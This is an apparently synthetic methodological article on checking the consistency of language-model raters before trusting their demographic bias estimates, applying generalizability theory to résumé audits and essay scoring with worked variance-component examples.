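# Measuring the reliability of language models as raters before trusting their bias estimates

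## What a bias estimate from a language model rater consists of

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score job applications, grade essays and assess patient cases, work that human readers used to do. A person or model that does this work is a rater. To find out whether a rater treats demographic groups differently, researchers usually change only the name on a document and check whether the score changes.

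A language model's score for a résumé often changes slightly when only the applicant's name changes. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had five models score résumés from 1 to 5, then score them again with names typical of different racial groups. On the agricultural résumés, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.26 with names typical of Black applicants and 4.16 with names typical of White applicants. Only the names differed, so the natural conclusion is that a Black name raises GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a point relative to a White name.

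On the human-resources résumés in the same experiment, however, GPT-4o leaned the other way and by more, averaging 4.12 with Black names and 4.30 with White ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored the agricultural résumés 0.24 higher with White names than with Black ones. GPT-4o's average for the agricultural résumés in their original form was 4.06, lower than with names from any group, so adding a name at all moved the score about as much as switching between two names did. The tenth-of-a-point difference may also rest on very few ratings. The agricultural averages are all multiples of 0.02, as fifty ratings would produce (for example, ten résumés rated on the study's five criteria). If so, a net five ratings, each one step higher, account for the whole difference.

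The difference of a tenth of a point may still be real. But it was measured with one model, one scoring prompt, one batch of résumés and one set of names, and changing any of these might have changed it.

### How a language model works as a rater

To use a language model as a rater, a researcher or employer sends it a prompt containing an instruction, a rubric and the document to be rated. The instruction describes the task and often assigns the model a role, while the rubric sets out what earns a high or low score. The model answers with a score or a decision. The prompt that Wen and colleagues wrote contains a job description and five criteria, including relevance and cultural fit, with a description for each step of the scale. For relevance, 1 means none and 5 means a perfect match to the job.

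Other audits of how language models judge résumés have used different prompts, any of which would seem sensible. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, told eight public chatbot services to act as a recruiter with more than twenty years of experience and to give a number from 1 to 100, followed by reasons. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used a scale from 0 to 100. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had models estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short recommendation instead of giving a score.

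A configuration is one complete combination of model, instruction, rubric wording, response format and sampling settings used to run the rater. A run is a single call to the model. Sampling settings matter because a model normally picks each next word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

### The matched-pair audit

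A matched pair is two versions of a document that differ only in a demographic signal, or cue. The cue is most often a name, but it can also be a pronoun, a dialect or an explicit label. The group gap is the average difference in score or approval rate between the two versions.

The design comes from labour economics. Economists had long compared Black and White workers with similar recorded skills, but employers see things about an applicant that surveys leave out, so two workers who looked alike in the data might not have looked alike to an employer. Some researchers instead sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes three problems with this method. Two people matched on height, dialect and dress still differ in other ways. The actors knew the purpose of the study and could adjust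 their behaviour to fit it. The method also cost so much that researchers could afford only a few pairs, so a single pair could drive the result.

In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent close to 5,000 fictitious paper résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four résumés per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates, tested them on members of the public in Chicago, and dropped those, like Maurice and Jerome, that people did not readily associate with the expected race. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black names.

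Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, in pairs with one Black and one White name, and found an average gap of 2.1 percentage points. The standard deviation across companies was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The size of the gap, and for gender its direction, therefore depended on which company was rating the applications.

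Language models allow a stricter version of the design. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experimenters send different résumés and rely on randomisation to balance out the differences. A model that keeps no memory between calls can score the same document under both names. Gao and colleagues did this with the name lists from the two field experiments, building 24,024 pairs of profiles with identical education, work history, age and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the approach to medical decisions.

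Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap is an average over more than a thousand employers, each of whom read a handful of résumés. An audit of a language model, however, typically gives thousands of documents to one configuration, so it provides a lot of information about documents but very little about raters.

### What else can move the score

The direction of a bias can vary between documents. Keita and colleagues caution that outputs for a single résumé can differ in either direction, so the female version may score higher on one résumé and the male version on another. Results also vary between names within a group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, callback rates for Black women ranged from 2.2 percent for Aisha to 9.6 percent for Ebony, and for White men from 5.9 percent for Todd to 15.9 percent for Brad. Chance could explain much of this variation, because each female name appeared on about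 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. A formal test detected differences only among the Black women's names. Still, if an audit uses two or three names per group, its bias estimate will include any effects peculiar to those names.

The wording of a request can vary: an instruction may or may not assign a role, and a rubric may list its criteria in a different order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, treats two wordings as interchangeable if they convey the same rubric, scale and descriptors. It treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. The response format also has an effect, because a 100-point scale can register a small shift anywhere, whereas a yes-or-no answer registers one only when it moves the candidate across the threshold.

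A bias estimate also depends on the model and its version. Companies update their systems without notice, so the same product name may refer to a different rater a few months later. Two current variants from one company can also disagree. Webster found that the fast and slow versions of Google's Gemini scored the same underqualified résumé nearly 30 points apart, out of 100. Scores can also vary between runs on identical input. When Webster resubmitted résumés with the name blacked out, some models' scores barely changed, while the slow Gemini's scores for the underqualified candidate had a standard deviation equal to 29.5 percent of their mean. Keita and colleagues add another source of variation, the number of word fragments into which a model splits the text.

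Much of this does not affect a group gap. If a strict wording lowers every résumé's score by half a point, both scores in a matched pair fall equally and the subtraction removes the effect. Such across-the-board strictness or leniency is called severity, and it leaves a matched-pair design largely unaffected, though a rater that gives nearly everyone top marks has little room left to show a preference. Llama scored the original agricultural résumés in *FAIRE* 0.42 higher than GPT-4o did, and that alone would not matter. The problem is anything that changes the difference between the two names' scores, as the switch from GPT-4o to Llama did when it reversed the gap. The gap-by-prompt variance measures how much the gap changes from one acceptable wording to another, and an audit with a single wording cannot estimate it.

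### Consistency, accuracy and equal treatment

A rater is consistent if it gives the same document the same score again. It is accurate if its scores agree with a correct standard, such as the verdict of an expert panel. It treats groups equally if it gives both documents in a matched pair the same score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference between consistency and accuracy with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is consistent but inaccurate. Unequal treatment would be like the thermometer reading two degrees too high in only some rooms.

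In the invented scores below, four raters each score a strong and a weak résumé under two names, in two runs. The correct scores are 4 for the strong résumé and 2 for the weak one.

| Rater | Strong, name A | Strong, name B | Weak, name A | Weak, name B | Average, strong / weak | Average gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent only | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 1 |
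| Accurate on average only | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 1 | 4 / 2 | 1 |
| Equal on average only | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 |
| Consistent and equal | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 |

A rater can be accurate on average and still be biased. A rater that gave every document its correct score could not treat the groups differently, because the correct score is the same under both names. But studies generally report accuracy as an average difference or a correlation, and both can look good despite substantial systematic error. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated data in which the model ratings gave longer answers extra credit that the human ratings did not. Repeated runs agreed closely, and the combined model scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual benchmarks for agreement. None of these checks detected the extra credit for length. Because Kishore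 planted the error, the simulation shows that such checks can miss a bias, but not how often they do.

Webster describes a real counterpart to the rater that gives everyone a 3 and calls it the "Illusion of Neutrality". In a second experiment, Webster gave the chatbots résumés that did not fit the job and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that had looked relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant. Unlike the invented rater, every model had separated the strong, middling and weak résumés in the first experiment. Even so, a gap of zero is poor evidence of fairness when the rater's scores depend little on what is in the document.

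The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter treats consistency as a precondition for any measurement. That is right for one applicant's score, but a group gap is an average over many pairs of documents. Averaging reduces random error, so even an inconsistent rater can yield a precise gap if there are enough pairs. Adding pairs does not remove an error that they all share, such as the effect of odd wording in the instruction.

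### Why one error term is not enough

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models existed. In classical test theory, their older framework, an observed score is a true score plus a single error term. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues split that error into its sources in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan developed the approach at length in *Generalizability Theory* (2001). Generalizability theory treats each condition of measurement that could have been different as a facet, and estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet and each combination. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives the example of a writing test with 100 people, four essay topics and two markers. Lasting differences between the people contribute a variance of 0.25.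 Differences in which topics suit which people contribute 0.15, and differences in which people each marker favours contribute only 0.04. A testing body that knew only the total error might hire more markers, when it would do better to set more topics.

For a language model rater, the facets include wording, model and run. A researcher who repeats the same call and gets the same score has learned only about variation between runs. Brennan called a related difficulty "the problem of one". If a study includes only one condition of a facet, that facet's effect is mixed with the others and researchers cannot estimate it separately. Gao and colleagues gave each model all 24,024 pairs under one instruction, at temperature zero, and computed confidence intervals by resampling the job postings. Those intervals account for uncertainty from the sample of postings but not from the choice of instruction,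 and adding another 24,000 pairs under the same instruction would narrow them without correcting that omission.

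## Decide what the bias claim is meant to cover

Gao and colleagues' confidence intervals don't account for variation from the choice of instruction. This doesn't matter to a company that runs the same model under the same instruction, but a company that has written its own instruction may get a different gap. An auditor therefore has to decide what the result should cover before choosing prompts or models, because that decision determines which variation counts as error.

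A bias claim usually concerns one deployed configuration, one model under any reasonable instruction, or language models in general. An employer or its auditor needs a claim about the configuration in use, because no other configuration rates its applicants. A model developer needs a claim that holds across instructions, because it does not know what customers will write. A researcher who asks whether language models discriminate needs a claim that also holds across models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, argues that more ambitious claims require more evidence. A bias audit gets this extra evidence by varying what a narrower claim could hold fixed, such as the instructions or the model.

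### What each claim estimates

The claims are about different numbers, even when they rest on the same data. Let G(m, q) be the group gap that model m shows under wording q, averaged over all the documents and names of interest. It has four parts:

G(m, q) = γ + a(m) + b(q) + c(m, q)

Here γ is the average gap over all acceptable models and wordings, and a(m) is how far model m's average differs from γ. The term b(q) is how far wording q shifts the gap in every model, and c(m, q) is the remaining shift specific to model m under wording q. A claim about a deployed configuration is about G(m, q). A claim about a model is about γ + a(m), because the shifts due to wording average to zero over all acceptable wordings. A claim about language models in general is about γ.

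Suppose three models, each tested under three wordings, showed the following gaps on a five-point scale. The numbers are invented, and a positive gap means the model favoured group A.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Z | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

An employer that runs model X under wording 1 is responsible for a gap of 0.20, regardless of the results in the other eight cells. The developer of X would report 0.10. A researcher would report the average of all nine cells, 0.02, and should also report the spread, because the gaps for X and Y run in opposite directions, as companies' gender gaps did in Kline and colleagues' field experiment.

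An employer that relies on its vendor's audit can be less sure of the bias in its own deployment. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) points out that each deployment uses one phrasing of the instruction and is subject to whatever variance comes with that choice. If the vendor reports the average of 0.10 for model X, the employer's own wording could still produce 0.20 or 0.05. The employer can find out only by testing that wording.

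Positive and negative findings also generalise differently. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) separates claims that some model does a thing from claims that no model does. One well-measured gap of 0.20 is enough to show that a language model can favour group A. Model Y's gap of exactly zero under wording 1 is no evidence about the other cells, and Y favours group B under both other wordings.

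### The object of measurement and the admissible conditions

Generalizability theory names these choices. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are supposed to describe or tell apart, such as the pupils in a writing test. The universe of admissible observations is the set of conditions under which the investigator would accept a score, such as any essay topic of a certain kind, marked by any qualified reader. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, leaves that set to the investigator. One investigator may accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as markers, while another wants high-school teachers. Neither is wrong, but readers need to know which universe a study used before they can judge whether its results apply to their own case.

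A study may then generalize to only some of the conditions it would admit. In Brennan's example, an investigator called Smith wants scores that would hold up with other topics and markers, so both facets are random. A colleague called Jones takes over Smith's data but would reuse the same topics every time, so for Jones the topics are a fixed facet. Jones's scores are more reliable than Smith's, but Jones can't draw conclusions about different topics.

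Whether a condition is fixed or random depends on what the claim is meant to cover. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyse pupils' texts that two raters marked on eight scales, including organization, vocabulary and spelling. If writing in the mother tongue and writing in a second language count as separate fields, the eight scales can be treated as the complete set and are fixed, but if the claim is about writing in general, they are one of many sets that experts could have drawn up and are random.

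For the three bias claims the facets fall out as follows. "Wording" includes the role description and the output format.

| Claim about | Model | Wording | Documents, names and runs | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deployed configuration | Fixed | Fixed | Random | An employer or its auditor |
| One model under any reasonable instruction | Fixed | Random | Random | A model developer |
| Language models in general | Random | Random | Random | A researcher |

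Even the employer's claim has random facets, because next month's applicants will have other résumés and other names. Brennan shows that at least one facet must always vary, because if every facet is fixed, each repetition of the measurement uses identical conditions and all error is zero by definition, which no real procedure achieves.

In most uses of the theory, the object of measurement is the document or its author. In a bias audit, the object is the rater, which may be a configuration, a model or a class of models, and the documents become a facet. Brennan mentions a similar reversal in evaluation studies, where school classes are often the object and their pupils are conditions of measurement.

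The switch matters because a reliability figure applies only to the object it was computed for. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model scores the answers of others. The study tested 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, a single judge's reliability in telling the 42 combinations apart could not exceed 0.600 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many questions were used. When the object was the model instead of the combination, the ceiling fell to 0.404, because more than half of the variance between combinations came from the prompt configurations.

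In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency from its verdicts and got 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from the correct verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another. In simulations, changing that spread moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

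Another reason for an audit not to reuse such figures is that it estimates the difference between two groups rather than a document's score. A rater's overall severity cancels out of that difference, but the interactions of group with wording, model and document remain. A model could rank résumés almost identically under ten wordings and still produce a different group gap under each, because the differences between good and bad résumés are usually far larger than a gap of a tenth of a point.

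### Which rewordings are admissible

If wording is a random facet, the auditor has to say which wordings belong to the universe. Under Kishore's rule, a rewording must keep the criteria, the scale and the descriptors of what earns each score. The auditor can still change the order of the descriptors, the role the instruction gives the model, or the format of the answer.

This invented rubric line is in the style of the résumé audits: "Relevance of experience. 1: none of the applicant's experience is relevant to the job. 3: some of it is. 5: all of it is."

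| Paraphrase | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Award 5 if all of the applicant's experience is relevant to the job, 3 if some of it is and 1 if none of it is. This is the score for relevance of experience." | Admissible |
| "Relevance of experience. 1: none of the applicant's experience is relevant to the job. 3: some of it is. 5: all of it is, with no breaks in employment." | Adds a criterion |
| "Relevance of experience. 1: none of the applicant's experience is relevant to the job. 3: some is. 5: all is." | Too close to the original |

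The admissible paraphrase reverses the order of the descriptors and turns a list into a sentence, but an applicant who deserves a 3 under the original wording still deserves that score.

Mentioning breaks in employment changes what the model is asked to rate. Both résumés in a matched pair would contain the same break, but a model might excuse it under a man's name and penalise it under a woman's. The gap between their scores would then change because the rubric's content had changed, and counting that as sensitivity to wording would overstate how unstable the original rubric is.

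A paraphrase that merely drops a few words belongs in the universe, and even small edits can matter. Lin describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that language models had shown. But an audit made up only of near-copies covers a small part of the universe, and agreement among ten of them would be weak evidence of how a model responds to an instruction that another competent person wrote from scratch. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases conceal error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had a language model write the variants and therefore treats the resulting estimate of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound.

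Some cases need to be decided in advance. Returning the score as a bare number or inside a structured data record is a change of output format. Moving from a five-point score to a yes-or-no answer is a change of scale. By this rule, Gao and colleagues' phone-screen question and Webster's 100-point score are different instruments, and a difference between their results does not measure the effect of wording. Role descriptions are usually harmless, but casting the model as a recruiter at a company committed to diversity bears directly on the behaviour under study, as does telling it to ignore race. Such instructions should be tested as a separate condition with its own result, not grouped with the neutral paraphrases.

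Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings and recommends that two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection. Three wordings are too few to estimate the variance due to wording precisely. Zhu simulated 200 studies that each scored 210 answers under three wordings. In the scenario where wording alone determined the judge's errors, the estimates of the wording variance averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across studies.

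### Whether the tested models can stand for others

Wordings are easy to think of as a sample, since anyone can write another. Models are harder to think of this way because a few companies make most of the ones that employers would consider, the companies train them on overlapping text, and researchers pick whichever are available. Everyone agrees that the model is fixed when the claim concerns one configuration or one model, but people disagree about whether it is fixed for broader claims.

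Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, because a benchmark could easily have used others, but treats models as fixed, because a model is a discrete choice by the researcher "with no meaningful population to sample from". The difficulty is partly in defining a population of models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises this problem for research on the internal workings of models. If someone finds a mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which other models should have it too, and on what grounds? The same question applies to a gap found in one résumé screener, and "all language models" is too broad an answer because it includes obsolete systems and ones that nobody has built yet.

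Three or four models also give a very poor estimate of how much models vary. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance in severity among three models was 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore therefore considers it a reasonable response to a small sample to treat the models as fixed and restrict the claim to them.

The case for treating models as a sample is that readers apply results to models beyond those tested. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to language models a warning from psycholinguistics about what the psychologist Herbert Clark called, in 1973, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters might each test whether people perform a task better on nouns than on verbs, using different small random sets of words. Both want a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports a conclusion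 only about the words tested. A study of language models makes the same common mistake when it analyzes five models but presents its finding in the title or abstract as one about language models in general. Findings about specific models also become outdated quickly, because companies replace those models.

Treating a facet as random also doesn't require a complete list of models and a random draw from it. In Brennan's account, the investigator declares which markers would be acceptable. Anand does the same for models, taking as the main universe six current judges that a practitioner might use. As a check, Anand also uses a panel of nine, which adds a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of a model already included. The ceiling on a single judge's reliability on MT-Bench fell from 0.798 with the six judges to 0.600 with the nine, and Anand concludes that a reliability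 figure is undetermined unless the universe of judges is stated.

Shared training is the more serious objection. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. By a standard formula for correlated observations, nine such judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / [1 + 8 × 0.391]). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

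Kohli's result bears less directly on sampling than it seems to, because it measures how often models are wrong together, not how similar their group gaps are. And if current models have all absorbed the same association from similar text, a claim about current models should include that association, so agreement among nine of them is a reasonable sign that a tenth would behave alike. But because their training is similar, we can't treat nine agreeing models as nine separate confirmations that the scores are right, or extend the finding to models trained on quite different data.

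An analysis can account for similarity between models in the same family. Anand found that five openly downloadable models disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, so three versions of one company's model provide less information than one model from each of three companies. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which compares models' mathematical ability across languages, gives each family its own random effect so that versions of the same model aren't treated as independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, does the same and warns that confidence intervals are too narrow otherwise. The drawback is that the effective sample size becomes the number of families, which may be five or six.

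An author who treats the models as fixed may write that these five models, averaged over acceptable wordings, favoured White names by a tenth of a point. Treating them as a sample lets the author write that models an employer could buy this year favour White names on average, and perhaps give a range in which the next such model's gap would probably fall. A buyer choosing an untested model wants that range, and only the sampling approach supplies it. If the models come from just two or three families, the range will usually be too wide to help, and it is better to treat the models as fixed, provided that the title and abstract also name them. The report should give each model's gap separately, so that readers interested in a different set of models can still use the results.

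## Measure how consistent the rater's scores are

After deciding which wordings and models a claim covers, the auditor next measures how much the same document's scores vary across them. Many studies check only whether repeated runs agree, or whether one configuration agrees with a human rater. Neither check changes the wording or the model, so neither can show that an applicant would have scored a point lower under an equally good instruction.

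### Split each score into its parts

In the basic design, every model scores every document under every wording, several times over. Documents, wordings and models are then crossed. Runs are nested within each combination of the three, because the third run of one combination has no special connection to the third run of another. Kishore writes each score as an overall mean plus a series of deviations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

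X(d, q, m, r) = μ + d + q + m + dq + dm + qm + dqm + e

X is the score that document d receives from model m under wording q in run r, and μ is the mean of all scores. A G-study estimates the variance of each deviation, written σ²(d), σ²(q) and so on.

Kishore's worked example uses simulated data. No learner wrote anything and no language model scored anything. Kishore generated the numbers from variances chosen beforehand, as if three models had scored 120 written requests in which learners of English asked a professor for more time. The scale ran from 0 to 5, and each model scored each request five times under each of four wordings, which makes 7,200 ratings. The G-study gave these estimates:

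| Component | What it captures | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document, σ²(d) | Some documents score higher in every configuration | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording, σ²(q) | Some wordings lower every score | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model, σ²(m) | Some models are stricter with everything | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Document by wording, σ²(dq) | Wordings rank the documents differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Document by model, σ²(dm) | Models rank the documents differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
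| Wording by model, σ²(qm) | A wording makes one model stricter but not another | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| All three, σ²(dqm) | A document does well only with a particular model and wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run and residual, σ²(e) | Identical calls return different scores | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The user of the scores wants the document variance, and the rest is error. If a strict wording takes half a point off every résumé, that effect goes into σ²(q). If it takes a point off only the résumés that list no degree, some applicants overtake others, and that change in ranking goes into σ²(dq).

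The variance among the five runs of the same call gives σ²(e) directly. When those runs are averaged, a fifth of σ²(e) remains in the variance between combinations. Subtracting it leaves the variance that comes from the documents, wordings, models or their combinations. In practice, an analyst fits a mixed-effects model with a random term for every row of the table except the last, and the free R package lme4 is enough for this. The method tolerates missing scores. When Kishore deleted 3 percent of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

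### Ranking and thresholds need different coefficients

A D-study uses the components to predict how reliable an average would be over some other number of wordings (n_q), models (n_m) and runs (n_r). Some decisions depend only on the order of the documents. The relevant error then includes only the components that change the order:

σ²(δ) = σ²(dq)/n_q + σ²(dm)/n_m + σ²(dqm)/(n_q n_m) + σ²(e)/(n_q n_m n_r)

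Other decisions depend on the level of the score, so differences in severity count as well:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(q)/n_q + σ²(m)/n_m + σ²(qm)/(n_q n_m)

The generalizability coefficient is σ²(d) / [σ²(d) + σ²(δ)], and the dependability coefficient is σ²(d) / [σ²(d) + σ²(Δ)]. Both range from 0 to 1. An employer who interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants needs the generalizability coefficient, because a configuration that lowers every score equally would leave the same ten at the top. An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 3.5 needs the dependability coefficient, as does anyone comparing scores from studies with different instructions.

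For a single run of one configuration, the order-changing components in the simulated data add up to 0.386 (0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108). The generalizability coefficient is then 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74. Adding the three severity components raises the error to 0.525, which gives a dependability coefficient of 0.67.

The usual check, agreement across repeated runs, would have made the scores look much more reliable. Kishore also computed Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, across the five runs of each configuration, and it lay between 0.91 and 0.94. Repeated runs share a wording and a model, so any effect that the wording or model has on a particular document's score recurs in every run and looks like a real difference between documents. Counting σ²(dq), σ²(dm) and σ²(dqm) as signal instead of error raises the reliability from 0.74 to 0.93, which is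 within the range of alphas that Kishore found.

Kishore's D-study compares ways of spending more calls on each document:

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per document | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
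| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five runs of one configuration cost five times as much as one and raise the generalizability coefficient by only 0.04. Even an unlimited number of runs would not raise it above 0.80, because more runs reduce only σ²(e). Calling three different models once each gives a higher coefficient than calling the same model five times.

All these figures treat the models as random, meaning as a sample from a larger set. If the claim covers only the three models tested, the models are fixed and the quantity to measure is their shared average. The coefficient for four wordings and three models then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, although the scores are the same. A coefficient therefore means little unless the author also states which facets are fixed.

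### Errors that every configuration shares

None of these figures revealed the length bias that Kishore had planted in the simulated model scores, which added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length (roughly ten words). All 12 configurations shared the bias, so the G-study counted its effect as a real difference between documents. This helped raise σ²(d) to 1.089 for the models, compared with 0.871 for the humans, and a larger σ²(d) raises both coefficients. A single human rater had a generalizability coefficient of 0.69, so someone choosing by reliability alone would have preferred one model with one wording to one human.

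Kishore found the fault by subtracting the human average from the model average for each request and testing whether the difference grew with length. This test requires human scores for at least a sample of the documents and a guess about what the models might be rewarding. A preference for one demographic group would be hidden in the same way. If every configuration added a fifth of a point to résumés with White names, the analysis would count that as a difference between résumés, and this bias would make the rater look slightly more reliable.

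Real models share errors too. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons on rubrics that trained observers had also used. The models' ratings correlated more closely with one another than with the observers'. Keeping only the lessons on which several models all agreed often made the ratings worse at identifying the classes whose pupils learned most.

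### Severity in real essay scoring

Real models can differ in severity far more than Kishore's simulated ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four companies score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored these essays 30 points above the human reference scores, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points between the two models. All 12 models still had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores differences in average level.

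On the 1,400 English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while those of the models differed by 15 to 33 percent. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the highest and lowest of eleven averages will be further apart than the averages of two raters. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

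For the Portuguese essays, severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in scores, disagreement between models about particular essays for 14.3 percent, and runs for 7.8 percent. Applying the formulas above to Sunkavalli's components gives a single score from one model a generalizability coefficient of about 0.72 and a dependability coefficient of about 0.60. Both are probably too high, because the main experiment used one wording per language and some of that wording's effects will have been counted as real differences between essays.

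With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, judged against the human reference. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average severity from 100 human-scored essays and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent of all essays, but wrongful passes rose to 16 percent. A fixed correction can't remove disagreement about individual essays, and on three of the four English tasks the models' severity also depended on how good the essay was.

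In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) found a different pattern. They compared seven language models with two trained human raters on tasks from AP Chinese, a US exam that can earn school students college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories and two emails. The models differed less in severity than the two humans did, perhaps because each model was given sample answers with their scores. But the models disagreed more about which students were better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. The study is weak evidence about human raters in general, because it had only two, and about current models, because the ones it tested are old (GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0).

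Song and colleagues' more lasting finding is that consistency depends on whether the scores are meant to measure a piece of writing or the student who wrote it. When two models scored the same piece, their scores correlated at 0.54 on average for stories and 0.65 for emails. But an exam is supposed to measure how well a student writes, and a student may write one good email and one poor one. When the analysis treated the task as random, the coefficients for a single model and a single task fell to 0.39 for stories and 0.29 for emails. The figures for human raters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.57 for stories and from 0.85 to 0.54 for emails.

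### Why the largest source of error differs between tasks

Messing measured the variance components for several tasks. In the safety task, three models decided whether a chatbot's response to a hazardous request was safe. Each model judged 141 responses eight times with every combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls. Disagreement between models about particular responses was the largest component, at 43.9 percent of the variance. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5 percent. In another task, the same models judged how conservative political texts were, either on a scale from 1 to 5 or by comparing two texts. The table compares these results with Sunkavalli's, in rounded percentages of the variance.

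| Task | Documents | Model severity | Document by model | Document by wording | Runs and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays, 0 to 1,000 | 60 | 17 | 15 | Not varied | 8 |
| Safety, safe or unsafe | 22 | Under 1 | 44 | 4 | 29 |
| Ideology, 1 to 5 | 72 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| Ideology, two texts compared | 13 | 21 | 30 | 4 | 31 |

Much of the contrast comes from how much the documents within each set differ from one another. The models classed 94 percent of the safety responses as safe, usually unanimously, so there was little real variation and the few borderline cases had the most influence on the result. The political texts varied widely, so the same amount of disagreement would have been a smaller share of the total variation.

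Consistency also depends on the criterion being scored. Messing ran a similar analysis on multiple-choice questions with known answers, and question difficulty was the largest source of variance. Models judging whether a refusal is adequate, or whether an essay is well organised, can apply the same rubric and still disagree. The two ideology rows suggest that the response format also has an effect, though Messing warns that the comparison changed the question along with the format.

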